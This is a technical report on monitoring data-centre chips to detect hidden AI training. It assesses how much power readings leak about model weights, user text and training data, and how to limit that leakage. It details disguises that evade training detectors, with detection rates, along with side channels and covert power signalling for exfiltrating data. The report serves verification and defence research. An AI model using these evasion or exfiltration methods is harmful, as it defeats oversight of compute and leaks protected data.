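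The 1.6 TB of NVML counter data from 10,000 chips is too close to the model's 2 TB for the difference in size to offer real protection. The difference would disappear with 13,000 chips, or if the weights contained only 12 bits of information each. The latter is possible because trained weights tend to cluster near zero and do not use the full range of 16-bit values.

The record's size of 1.6 TB is not evidence that the counters leak weights. Clock speeds and temperatures barely change from one second to the next, chips that work in step produce similar readings, and part of what remains is noise. The record probably contains far less than 1.6 TB of information, and only some of that would concern the weights. Finding out how much would require measuring how strongly the readings depend on the weights.

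The current probe records more data than the size of the model after about 37 hours on one chip. At the slower rate of 39,000 readings a second, which Gargiulo and Kulp found almost as useful for recognising workloads, one chip would still produce about 500 GB in 100 days, and four chips would produce 2 TB, the size of the model. The amount of data recorded therefore cannot rule out the theft of a whole model through such a sensor, so the case for the probe's safety has to rest on the physics of the supply current and on experiments.

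A sensor's record can be far too small to contain a model and still be large enough to reveal small secrets, such as the model's architecture. This applies to every sensor, including the facility meter. A 256-bit encryption key takes up no more space than eight seconds of the meter's record, and noting whether a run was active on each of 100 days takes 100 bits. In the A40 test, the two counters produced 1,680 readings in two minutes, or about 3.4 kB at 16 bits each, while picking one model out of eight takes only three bits.

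### User inputs

The text that people send to a model is often more sensitive than the model's architecture. Hardware activity could reveal this text, and some of the clearest evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains several smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) reconstructed 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from lists of the experts selected in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

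Expert selections can carry several times the information needed to identify a token, which helps explain why text can be reconstructed from them. In gpt-oss-20b, each of 24 layers picks four of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 combinations. That is about 15 bits per layer, or at most 363 bits per token. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated that the actual figure was no more than 206 bits, because the model uses some combinations more than others. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. Adding random errors to the selections made the reconstruction less accurate but did not prevent it.

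However, Nuriyev and Kulp already had the expert selections, and did not show that a power probe, an antenna or any other physical sensor could obtain them. They cite earlier work that inferred selections from a GPU's performance counters, and they consider physical sensors another plausible source. In one scenario directly relevant to monitoring, a data centre places different experts on different chips, so the activity of each chip might show which experts the model is using. They tested only short passages, using selections from all 24 layers and a decoder trained on 100 million tokens of known text.

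Slow counters can hold very little of a language model's text. nacicankaya's estimate for chips serving a language model works out to about 1,500 tokens a second per chip. The nine counters record 144 bits per chip each second, enough for about eight tokens chosen at random. Real text is more predictable and needs fewer bits per token, but even if it needed only a tenth as many, the counters could hold at most about 80 of the 1,500 tokens. A current probe records 120 million bits a second, which is more than enough to hold all the text.

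Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, used voltage sensors to reconstruct the images and audio that users gave to a neural network. The sensors and the network were on the same FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. This shows that inputs can leak through power, but FPGAs usually run much smaller models than data-centre GPUs do, so it is weak evidence of how much would leak from an H100.

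Observers can also learn about a conversation without seeing its text. Using radiation from the RTX 4090, Horvath and colleagues could count the tokens the model generated, because each token required a separate pass through the model.

### Training data

There is less evidence about training data, and it mostly concerns membership, meaning whether a particular item was in the training set. A membership leak can matter in a copyright case, or to a patient whose records a hospital may have used. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) inferred membership with 81% accuracy for a language-type model running on an Intel server processor. Their software shared the processor with the model and timed its own calculations. The processor turns off its matrix circuits when they are idle to save power, and the delay in turning them back on showed how much work the model had done.

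Despite its 81% accuracy, the test would mostly flag the wrong documents if few of those checked were in the training set. It correctly identified 78% of the items that were in the training set and 84% of those that were not. If someone checked 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training set, the test would flag 78 of those 100 along with 1,584 others, so only about one in 21 flagged documents would have been in the training set.

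The leak came from timing on a shared processor, not from a power meter or an outside sensor. On the same kind of processor, Kalyanapu and colleagues also used timing to identify which expert a mixture-of-experts model had chosen. Of the channels open to a verifier, the timing challenges of Monfared and colleagues are the most similar to this setup, because they run puzzles on the chip alongside the model. A verifier that used them would need to check what the response times reveal besides the chip's workload.

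Recovering the training text itself from power readings would be much harder. The facility meter's readings contain too little data to encode the full text, since the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla take up about 3 TB even at 18 bits each. As with weights, this limit doesn't rule out small leaks, because a password or the name of a data supplier could fit in a few bytes.

| Study | What the researchers recovered | Sensor and readings per second | Distance | Hardware |
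|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Structure: types and settings of layers | Magnetic sensor, 47,000 | Millimetres from the power cable | Desktop cards |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Structure: family, layers and attention heads of known models | The chip's power and temperature counters, about 7 | Software on the same chip | A40, a data-centre chip |
| Xiao and colleagues | Structure: types and settings of layers | Antenna, 8 million | Up to 6 metres, also through walls | Desktop cards |
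| Horvath and colleagues, close up | Weights: all 288 in one layer | Electromagnetic probe, 20 billion | Directly over the chip | Jetson Orin Nano board |
| Horvath and colleagues, at a distance | Weights: one exactly and two approximately, with seven neighbours known | Antenna, 4 million | 1 metre, through glass | RTX 4090, a desktop card |
| Nuriyev and Kulp | User text: 91.2% of tokens | None: they already had the expert selections | Not applicable | Not applicable |
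| Meyers | User inputs: images and audio | Voltage sensors | On the same chip | FPGAs |
| Kalyanapu and colleagues | Training data: membership, with 81% accuracy | Timing by software | Same processor | Intel server processor |

### Software that signals through power

The leaks described so far are unintended side effects of how chips work. Software can also leak information deliberately, by raising and lowering the chips' workload in a pattern that encodes a message. An employee of the operator could plant such software, as could a supplier whose code the operator uses without checking it thoroughly. Anyone who obtained the verifier's readings and knew the encoding could read the message.

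Meyers has shown a version of this on FPGAs. Changing how a neural network was trained strengthened the link between its calculations and its power draw, so that an observer could read the network's answers from the power signal without any modification to the hardware. A program with access to the values in a calculation can make them affect the power signal visibly, even if they may not ordinarily do so. This removes the protection that Maia and colleagues' finding seemed to offer.

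Such a program still can't send more than the facility meter records, which is 32 bits a second, and noise would reduce the usable rate. At an assumed one bit a second, a program could send a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes and about 1 MB in 100 days, enough for the settings of a training run and a good deal of source code. Sending the 2 TB model would take around 500,000 years. In a large hall, the program would also have to control many chips at once, because the meter would hardly register a change on one of them.

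Much slower channels can still be useful to an attacker. Kalyanapu and colleagues built one using an Intel processor's power-saving feature and read data from the machine's memory over a busy network at 0.067 bits per second. At that speed, reading a 256-bit key takes about an hour.

Sensors on individual chips would raise the limit enormously. If a program could send 1,000 bits a second through a current probe, a rate that none of these studies has demonstrated, probes on 10,000 chips could leak the whole 2 TB model in about 19 days. nacicankaya's proposed gateway would let through roughly 100 bits a second from the entire site. An operator that used such a gateway but sent raw probe readings to a verifier outside the building would therefore create a much faster way to leak data.

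## Limiting what the verifier learns

A designer can limit what a monitor reveals at several points between the sensor and the verifier. The easiest place to start is the sensor, because data the monitor never collects doesn't need protection.

### Sampling more slowly

A sensor that takes r readings a second can follow only changes slower than r/2 cycles a second. Lowering the rate removes the fastest part of the signal, where most of the detail about individual calculations should lie. It may also remove the evidence of training, depending on how fast that evidence changes.

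Gargiulo and Kulp tested this by keeping only a fraction of the readings in their 930 recordings of undisguised work on an H200. At the full rate of 9.77 million readings a second, their detector was 96.6% accurate at sorting five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. Accuracy was 96.1% with one reading in 32, 94.9% with one in 64, 92.1% with one in 128, and 94.6% with one in 256, or about 38,000 a second. Macro-F1, a score that counts both missed and mistaken identifications and weights the three classes equally, was 0.955 at the full rate. It was lowest at one in 128, at 0.901, and was 0.928 at one in 256.

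The 256-fold reduction raised the number of wrong answers from about 32 to about 50 in 930. The slowest recordings contained even less information than those at one in 128 but gave better results, so accuracy probably dipped at one in 128 because the detector's features fit that rate poorly. In every phase of AI work, typically more than 98% of the signal's power lay below 20 kHz, and 38,000 readings a second can capture frequencies up to 19 kHz. The phases of training differed most below 200 Hz, so a much slower probe might also work, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test lower rates.

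Slowing the probe this much protects a model's weights better than its architecture. The slower record is 256 times smaller and lacks the fast detail where traces of individual weights would appear. But Maia and colleagues recovered the layers of small networks using a magnetic sensor that took 47,000 readings a second, which is hardly faster than the slowed probe.

The loss of accuracy could also be greater when an operator disguises its training. Gargiulo and Kulp caught their hardest disguise with an extra rule that looks for a brief dip in the current. To avoid mistaking an idle chip for training, the rule checks for high-frequency noise, which in an idle chip includes a tone at 500 kHz. A probe that takes 38,000 readings a second is too slow to measure that tone. A verifier should therefore test a sampling rate on disguised training as well before choosing it.

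The designer should use the lowest sampling rate that still meets the required detection rate, for a fixed false-alarm rate and the disguises that the verifier expects. Faster sampling exposes more information than detection needs. If the monitor reads each of n chips r times a second for T seconds, and each reading takes b bits, the record contains at most n × r × b × T bits. The required sampling rate differs by channel. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, one reading a second was enough because nine counters supplied the information, while a simulated facility meter needed about two readings a second.

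The designer can also reduce T. A probe that recorded for five seconds at a random moment in each hour would collect 1/720 as much data as one that ran continuously. At 38,000 readings a second, that is under 700 MB per chip in 100 days instead of almost 500 GB. A training run of several weeks would still appear in hundreds of recordings, though a short run could fall between recordings.

Taking fewer readings does not necessarily remove fast signals, because they can reappear as slower ones, just as a spinning wheel on film can seem to turn slowly backwards. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a meter taking two readings a second could not directly follow cadences faster than once a second, but the detector still found such cadences in their slower form. To keep fast signals out, a designer has to filter them before the meter takes its readings. With a sharp filter, the same meter would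 need about 3.4 readings a second to cover all the cadences. The operator can inspect an electrical filter, but if the sampling rate is set in software, the operator has to trust the verifier not to raise it later.

### Adding up many chips

A meter on a rack or hall measures the combined power of its chips directly, so neither side has to trust software to add up separate readings. The total hides differences between chips, such as which ones are serving a particular customer or which experts a mixture-of-experts model is using, but it still shows what the chips do together, including the start and end of a large run.

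Summing signals across chips makes large runs easier to detect and small ones harder, because independent fluctuations partly cancel while the synchronized pattern of a run does not. A run that fills a hall of 10,000 chips should stand out about 100 times more clearly than it would on one chip, but a small run may be hidden by fluctuations from the other chips. A verifier that enforces a limit on very large runs therefore loses little by summing, but one that has to find small fine-tuning jobs could miss most of them.

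If the readings come from separate chips, encryption can hide the individual values while a computer adds them up. In Penrose, the profiling system that McDougall, Davies and colleagues presented, software sorts each chip's sampled readings into 128 bins and encrypts the count in each bin. The encryption has the property that

E(a) × E(b) = E(a + b),

where E(a) is the encrypted form of a. A server can multiply the encrypted counts from many chips to get an encrypted total without learning any of them, and only the chip designer has the key to decrypt the total. In a simulation of 100,000 chips, one server was enough and the average slowdown was 0.045%.

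Penrose assumes that the server and the chip designer do not pool what they know, and that the users are volunteers with no reason to send false readings. A verifier could not make these assumptions. Penrose also sorts readings into bins, which discards their order and therefore the training cadence. A monitor would instead have to add up readings taken at the same moment, using sensors whose output the operator could not falsify.

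### Adding noise

Adding random noise to the readings can also hide details. Differential privacy, the formal version of this method, ensures that including or leaving out any one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. McDougall and colleagues considered differential privacy for Penrose but rejected it because the noise spoiled the detailed statistics that chip designers wanted. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that applied differential privacy or deliberate noise to power traces for AI monitoring.

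Noise would probably protect some secrets much better than others. If a pattern recurs n times, averaging the recordings reduces random noise by a factor of √n. A training run that repeats its step once a second gives 86,400 repetitions a day, enough to reduce the noise almost 300-fold if the observer can line them up. This helps a verifier recognise training, but it also helps someone trying to learn the model's architecture, because the layers repeat at every step too. A user's prompt may pass through the model only once, so it is much easier to hide.

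A facility meter may have room for added noise. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter with 4 watts of noise on a load that peaked at 850 watts. In the frequency range they searched, the meter noise had about a thousandth of the power of the background fluctuations from training. The noise's amplitude could therefore rise roughly thirtyfold before it matched the fluctuations, though real data centres may differ from the simulation.

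The two sides would also have to agree on who generates the noise. A verifier that knew the random numbers behind the noise could subtract it, and an operator that chose them could use the noise to hide training. Both sides would need to contribute to the random numbers or accept a shared device that generates them in secret.

### Keeping features and deleting the trace

A detector no longer needs the power trace once it has calculated the features it uses. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced each five-second recording, about 49 million readings, to 30 numbers, including the share of the signal in each of 14 frequency bands and how often the chip switches between active and quiet periods. At four bytes each, the features take up 120 bytes, while the trace takes up about 73 MB. Deleting the trace removes the detailed sequence from which someone might reconstruct a model's layers.

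The choice of features determines what else the verifier can learn from the record. Gargiulo and Kulp's features do not depend on the absolute size of the signal, so they do not directly measure how much power a chip is using. Rahman and Tajdari left average power and utilization out of the second stage of their detector, partly so that operators could not fool it by imitating normal levels. Leaving them out also withholds some commercial information, although the first stage still uses both. Features that separate training from inference might also distinguish one known model from another, but neither team tested how well theirs do this.

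A verifier that keeps only the features cannot go back and check old recordings for a new pattern. In Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest disguise, the optimizer update occupied only about 1% of the recording and barely changed features calculated over the full five seconds. They could add the rule for detecting a dip because they still had the traces.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues for keeping records because an operator then has to anticipate what future software might find in them. Cankaya, who also wrote the network-tap estimates published under the name nacicankaya, proposes that the operator store the records while the verifier holds only their hashes, as with network taps. Doing the same with power readings would let the verifier try new detectors on old traces without holding a copy. The operator would have to keep the traces safe,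 and the verifier would have to trust the device that produced the hashes.

### Releasing only a verdict

The next step is to run the detector on site and tell the verifier only whether it detected training. One yes or no every five minutes adds up to 28,800 bits (3.6 kB) over 100 days, while one a day adds up to 100 bits. The verifier would still learn when training took place, but almost nothing about the model.

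Those limits hold only if the verifier cannot keep testing the same recording. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability of training, which the user compares with an adjustable threshold. If a verifier could change the threshold and ask again, it could find the probability to within about a thousandth from ten answers. The two sides should therefore fix the threshold in advance or limit the number of answers.

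Withholding the evidence makes alarms harder to investigate, though it does not change the detection rate. When hidden training is rare, many alarms are false, and an inspector who sees only a yes cannot tell which ones. Cankaya warns that a cheating operator could blame every alarm on a malfunction, and that a verifier who treated every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on how much more the operator must disclose after each unresolved alarm.

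The operator also needs to know that the program releases nothing else. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a way for both parties to inspect a program, run it on private data and see only the result. The non-profit OpenMined demonstrated this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using data that the organisations did not want to reveal to each other. Unlike a human inspector, a program can erase what it has processed.

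If the operator inspects the whole detector, however, it learns exactly how the detector works and becomes a white-box evader. Harack notes that a party who knows the tests can prepare for them without obeying the rule behind them. The verifier could keep the detector's settings secret while both sides inspect the part that releases the answer. If that part sends one bit at a fixed time each day, even a malicious detector can reveal at most 100 bits in 100 days.

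### A device that both sides accept

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Radiation readings can help confirm that an object is a warhead, but detailed readings may also reveal its design. An information barrier is equipment that analyses the readings in isolation and shows inspectors only a yes or no. Cankaya cites as examples CIVET, which runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and TRIS, which uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

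The country that owns the warhead worries that the device will secretly record or transmit the design, while the inspectors worry that it will approve a fake. Opening the device may not settle either worry. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing how the manufacturer treated its silicon. The visible circuits stayed the same, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the sabotage. He says that three decades of work on electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty can trust have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

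A power monitor could be fairly simple too. After calculating the frequencies in a five-minute recording, Kimpson and colleagues' detector needs fewer than 20,000 comparisons to check 23 possible cadences across 36 time slices. A very basic processor could do that, though nobody has shown that rival states would accept one. The monitor would also hold less sensitive data than a device that inspects AI traffic, because it would contain power readings instead of model weights or users' text.

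Harack thinks confidential computing, which already exists on some commercial chips, is probably good enough to protect commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. For those, he suggests a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

Cankaya's proposal does not need a processor that everyone trusts. At least three small computer clusters from different suppliers would sit in an isolated room inside the operator's data centre. The operator would trust one, the verifier another and an outside party the third. The clusters would all receive the same data, and no answer could leave the room unless their outputs matched. The only parts that both sides would have to trust are simple ones, such as optical splitters and one-way links, which they could examine in a laboratory.

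The answer could still contain a hidden message in its timing or in small variations of the light. To prevent this, the operator's equipment would receive the answer and resend it at a batched or random time, while a splitter would return a copy so that the verifier could check that nothing had changed. A cluster could also leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so Cankaya would limit how many faults the parties tolerate before investigating.

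Cankaya's proposal is a working draft designed for network traffic, which the clusters can copy bit for bit. Power readings would be harder to handle because two sensors on the same cable would give slightly different values, and detectors using them might classify a borderline case differently. Sending one sensor's output to all three clusters would solve this, but both sides would then have to trust that sensor.

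### Shielding that also hides training

Even a perfect information barrier controls only the verifier's own readings, so someone with an antenna could still pick up signals from the chips. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes equipment that could weaken such signals in existing buildings. The proposal combines metal enclosures, filters on power cables, jammers, sensors and unannounced inspections. Its main purpose is to stop an operator from smuggling data past network taps, but the enclosures and jammers should also make eavesdropping by outsiders harder.

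MIRI's design aims to limit the data that can escape without blocking every signal. The maximum rate of a hidden link is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies available, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. To keep a link with a 1 GHz range below 1,000 bits a second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI estimates that the equipment for eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. That excludes guards and the hardware that inspectors might destroy.

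These defences would affect monitors differently depending on where the sensor sits. MIRI says power-line filters have to let through frequencies up to at least ten times that of the mains supply to avoid wasting power. The once-a-second swing in power during training should still reach a facility meter, while a fast current probe outside the filter would lose much of its signal. Metal enclosures block high-frequency radio signals well but let low-frequency magnetic fields through. These include fields below 200 Hz, where Gargiulo and Kulp found the clearest differences between phases of training.

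Smoothing the power supply is more of a problem for the verifier. A battery or other energy store can discharge while the chips work hard and recharge while they pause, so the load looks flat from outside. This hides the timing of a run from anyone who can read the site's meter, but it also removes the cadence that the verifier looks for. The presence of a battery is not evidence of cheating because, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, operators may have a legitimate reason to smooth their load: large swings in demand can disturb the electricity grid.

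The verifier can put its meter between the store and the chips, or measure the power flowing into and out of the store, which has to follow the same cadence. Both options work with a meter on the hall or row if the store serves the whole site. If each rack has its own store, the meter has to go inside the rack, where its readings cover fewer chips and reveal more about each one.

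## Detecting training from signals at the chip

A detector uses a stream of readings to determine whether a chip is training a model. Researchers usually build one by recording many jobs of known type and using machine learning to find the patterns that distinguish training. Rahman and Tajdari did this with NVML counters in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, published in June 2026, and Gargiulo and Kulp did it with a current probe a few months later. Both teams then tried to hide training from their own detectors.

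### From readings to a decision

The software first cuts the readings into windows. Rahman and Tajdari mostly used 30-second windows, so each held 30 readings from each of nine counters, or 270 numbers. The raw numbers are hard to compare because two windows from the same training run look different if they begin at different points in its cycle. The software therefore calculates features, which are summary numbers that depend much less on where a window begins.

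Rahman and Tajdari used 166 features. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, such as the average, the maximum and the spread, with 13 for each counter. Others describe how the readings change over time. Autocorrelation, for example, compares a signal with itself k seconds later:

r(k) = Σ(xₜ − m)(xₜ₊ₖ − m) / Σ(xₜ − m)²

Here xₜ is the reading at second t and m is the average over the window. If a chip's power rises and falls every ten seconds, r(10) is high and r(5) is negative. Counters read once a second can't directly track a step that repeats every second, so the detector has to rely largely on slower patterns, such as pauses between passes through the data and the way memory fills up at the start of a job.

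The detector is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, built from a different random sample of the labelled windows. The forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the chip is training. It was 98.2% accurate on Rahman and Tajdari's data. Logistic regression, which weighs each feature separately and adds up the results, was only 89.8% accurate, so combinations of features hold much of the evidence. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the forest's accuracy.

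The version meant for deployment uses two forests. The first classifies whether the chip is doing AI work and, if it is, the second classifies that work as training or inference. The first forest uses every feature, because memory use and power draw help to distinguish a language model from, say, video rendering. The second does not use absolute levels, such as average power or peak memory.

Signal levels, such as average power, are a poor guide to whether a chip is training because they depend heavily on the chip and the model. Suppose one chip averages 350 watts and typically varies by 70, while a larger chip doing the same job averages 700 watts and varies by 140. A detector that uses average power would have to treat them as different cases, but the ratio of variation to average is 0.2 for both. An operator can also imitate a signal's level more easily than its whole pattern over time.

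The drawback of splitting the decision is that training raises an alarm only if both forests classify it correctly. If the first forest mistakes a training job for scientific computing or cryptocurrency mining, the job never reaches the second, which detects training. Some of the disguises that Rahman and Tajdari tested were designed to cause this error.

### Why a fixed rule fails

A simpler monitor would compare one quantity with a fixed threshold. One candidate is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Engineers use it in the roofline model, which shows whether arithmetic or memory limits a program's speed.

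Take one layer with an n × n table of weights, stored at two bytes each, that processes b tokens at once. It performs 2bn² operations. It moves 2n² bytes of weights and 4bn bytes of inputs and outputs, so its arithmetic intensity is

2bn² / (2n² + 4bn) = b / (1 + 2b/n).

With n = 8,192, a single token gives about one operation per byte, and 2,000 tokens give about 1,300. An H100 needs roughly 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Training processes thousands of tokens together and easily exceeds that. Decode, the stage of inference that generates the answer token by token, usually falls well short. But prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, also handles many tokens at once.

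Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and found that 101 of them (35.3%) had arithmetic intensity in the same range as training. Image classifiers entered this range at larger batch sizes. Language-model prefill at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly, while decode remained limited by memory. The researchers chose these configurations as difficult cases, so the result doesn't imply that a third of real inference would look like training. But large AI services ordinarily have chips that process long prompts all day, and a fixed threshold could flag them continually.

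### Twenty kinds of disguise

For the main experiment, Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. The recordings total about 117 chip-hours. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and rendering. In 421 of the training runs, the researchers disguised what the chip was doing.

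The researchers developed the disguises over five rounds. In each round they looked for ways past the current detector, then retrained it with recordings of the new disguises and sometimes gave it new features. In the fifth round they played a white-box evader, who knew exactly how the fourth-round detector worked. By the end they had 20 families of disguise.

| Round | Broad kind of disguise | Detector trained on no disguises | Detector from the previous round | Final test with the family held out |
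|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | Same as previous column | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining earlier disguises | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Spreading disguised training across chips | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
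| 5 | White-box disguises | Not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The percentages are detection rates. The detector caught a family every time once it had trained on examples of it. In the held-out strategy test, the researchers left only one family out of the training data, so this test better shows how the detector would perform on something new.

The study's headline figure of 98.2% is the accuracy on 30-second windows from the whole collection, where the detector could train on other runs of the same disguise. Rahman and Tajdari present it as a baseline without evasion, but it covers 1,396 runs, and they made only 983 runs without a disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp wrongly describe it as the study's mean result on held-out strategies. That mean is 95.2% for the 18 families that do not rely on knowing the detector, and 92.2% for all 20.

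Even these averages overstate how well the detector would do against a real operator, because they weight every family of disguises equally and an operator would choose whichever disguise worked best. The lowest detection rate was 42.6%, for a white-box disguise that mixed LoRA fine-tuning with inference. Among disguises that needed no inside knowledge of the detector, the lowest rate was 59.1%, for training that kept the chip lightly loaded. Detection rates for three more families were between 80% and 90%. Most disguises also slow training, which may make them unattractive for a large run.

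The previous round's detector is a more realistic guide to how well detection works when a new disguise first appears. It caught only 48–57% of the third-round disguises, compared with 87–100% in the later held-out test. Part of the improvement came from features that the researchers designed after studying those disguises, so the later test benefited from that knowledge even though the recordings were left out of the training data.

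A verifier would also want its detector to work on GPU models missing from the training data. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a detector on eight of nine GPU models, it was at least 99.4% accurate on the one left out. Detectors trained on a single model did much worse, and those trained on consumer cards were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. Accuracy on new hardware therefore depends heavily on the variety of hardware in the training data.

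These nearly perfect results are hard to reconcile with the study's pooled test, in which the detector wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows without training. None of the work in those windows was disguised, so a detector that was nearly perfect on undisguised work should have flagged almost none of them. Rahman and Tajdari do not explain the difference. Until someone does, a verifier should plan for the higher false-alarm rate.

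### Training across several chips

The study's results look strongest for large training runs, which matter most for regulation. Rahman and Tajdari tested four families of disguise that spread training across several chips in a machine. The detector caught at least 99.6% of each family when they left that family out of the data used to build the detector. They conclude that hiding training on many chips is harder than hiding it on one.

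The disguises may have been weak, since a detector trained on no disguises already caught 72–100% of them. All four families were also multi-chip versions of two earlier single-chip disguises, so a detector tested on a held-out family could still train on similar ones. This makes the test easier than detecting an unfamiliar method.

Rahman and Tajdari write that their classifier succeeded partly because it learned to recognise traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, which carries the weights and gradients that GPUs must exchange during training. But none of the nine counters they list measures NVLink traffic. Two measure PCIe traffic, which goes to and from the host computer, and the paper lists NVLink throughput among the signals that a fuller monitor could add. The detector may have picked up the exchanges indirectly, perhaps because power changes when chips wait for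 each other, but the experiment does not test this. The detection rates are valid either way, but the paper gives no tested reason to expect them to hold on larger systems.

The tests used at most eight GPUs in a single machine, and the largest model in the training runs had 70 billion weights. A frontier run uses thousands of chips in many machines, connected by a different kind of network. Rahman and Tajdari expect such runs to remain distinctive because they require so much communication. That seems plausible, but an operator with thousands of chips also has more ways to divide the work than one with eight.

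Rahman and Tajdari also argue that, because training takes three times as much computation per token as inference, an operator can move the energy use around but cannot remove it without training less. But no counter records how many tokens a chip has processed, so the argument would help only a verifier that could check the number of requests separately.

### What a current probe adds

Gargiulo and Kulp used their current probe on an H200 that ran 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 other tasks. They recorded each model during inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA and training with gradient accumulation, in which the chip adds up gradients from several batches before it updates the weights. They recorded each model ten times in each of these modes, and each other task ten times, which gave 930 five-second traces, 680 of AI work and 250 of other tasks.

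They also used a two-stage random forest, which reached 97% accuracy on model families left out of its training data. Labelling every trace as training would have scored 55%, because that share of the traces came from training. The 97% is only loosely comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2%, because this test included no disguised workloads but did hold out whole model families.

A monitor can detect training from the optimizer update because the update involves little arithmetic. The chip spends most of the update reading and rewriting numbers in its memory, so the current falls and the remaining fluctuation is mostly at low frequencies. During the forward and backward passes, the current stays fairly steady.

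Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces with four disguises: breaking up the update, mixing training with inference, slowing training down, and mixing LoRA with inference ("diluted LoRA"). They trained the detector on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under every disguise except diluted LoRA, where it caught 48–88%. Rahman and Tajdari's detector also did worst on diluted LoRA, even though it used a different sensor.

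In diluted LoRA, the update takes up about 50 milliseconds, or 1%, of the five-second trace. Even if the current fell by 68% during that time, its average over the trace would change by less than 0.7%.

Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule therefore looks for the single quietest moment. They divided the trace into frames of half a millisecond, calculated the strength of the current e in each, and defined the depth of a dip as

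D = 1 − min(e₂₀) / median(e),

where e₂₀ is the average of e over 20 milliseconds. If the current falls to 32% of its usual strength for 20 milliseconds, D is 0.68, which was about the median for diluted LoRA. The rule changes a verdict of inference to training if D exceeds a threshold and, to rule out an idle chip, more than half of the signal's power during the dip lies below 10 kHz. With the rule, the detection rate rose to at least 98%.

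Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold, which was between 0.32 and 0.47 in different tests, using only undisguised recordings, so they did not tune it to the disguised traces. But they designed the rule itself after seeing why diluted LoRA escaped detection, and they report the improvement only for that disguise. The 98% therefore shows how well a verifier can do against a disguise it has studied, and the 48–88% is the better guide to its performance against unfamiliar ones.

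The rule can also increase false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the smallest threshold that added none on the undisguised recordings used to set it. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on others, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. An increase of 2.5 points would nearly double the 3.06% rate that Rahman and Tajdari found. Because the rule relies on a physical consequence of updating weights, it might catch other disguises in which the update is brief, but nobody has yet tested it on a disguise that its designers did not have in mind.

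Kimpson later rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors from their published recordings, without the dip rule, and tested them on his own H200. The first was trained only on undisguised work, and the second was also trained on the disguises. Both flagged all ordinary training, but only the second caught a run in which training and inference shared the chip without a set schedule. The second also flagged every window of permitted prefill as training, while the first flagged 2.4%.

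Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings consisted of prefill, so this kind of work was not new to the detector. One possible explanation is that the disguised traces contain a lot of inference labeled as training, which taught the detector to flag unfamiliar prefill. Kimpson's equipment also took fewer readings per second and filtered them differently. His version of the detector reached 91% accuracy on the original recordings instead of 97%, so part of the failure may come from how he rebuilt it. But a verifier would face similar differences whenever it installed its detector at a new site, and testing it only on new disguises would not reveal that it now flagged honest customers.

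### What 3% means across a data centre

If a verifier applied Rahman and Tajdari's detector once to each of 10,000 honest chips and 100 chips that were secretly training, its 3.06% false-alarm rate would produce about 306 false alarms. The detector caught 98.9% of training windows in the pooled test, so it should also flag about 99 of the training chips, and about one alarm in four would be genuine. If the operator used the disguise that the detector caught 42.6% of the time, the detector would flag only about 43 of the training chips, and about one alarm in eight would be genuine.

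With half-minute windows, an honest chip would produce about 88 false alarms a day at the same rate, so the verifier has to combine windows, for example by raising an alarm only when at least three of five are suspicious. If every window has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability of that is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For p = 0.0306 this is about 0.00027, which reduces the 306 flagged chips to about three.

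Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the detector mistakes one service's prefill for training, it will probably do so in every window, and combining windows will not help. In the extreme case, the detector flags the same 306 chips all day and never flags the other 9,694. The verifier could inspect the jobs on those chips once and add them to its examples of permitted work, but it would have to repeat this whenever customers changed what they ran.

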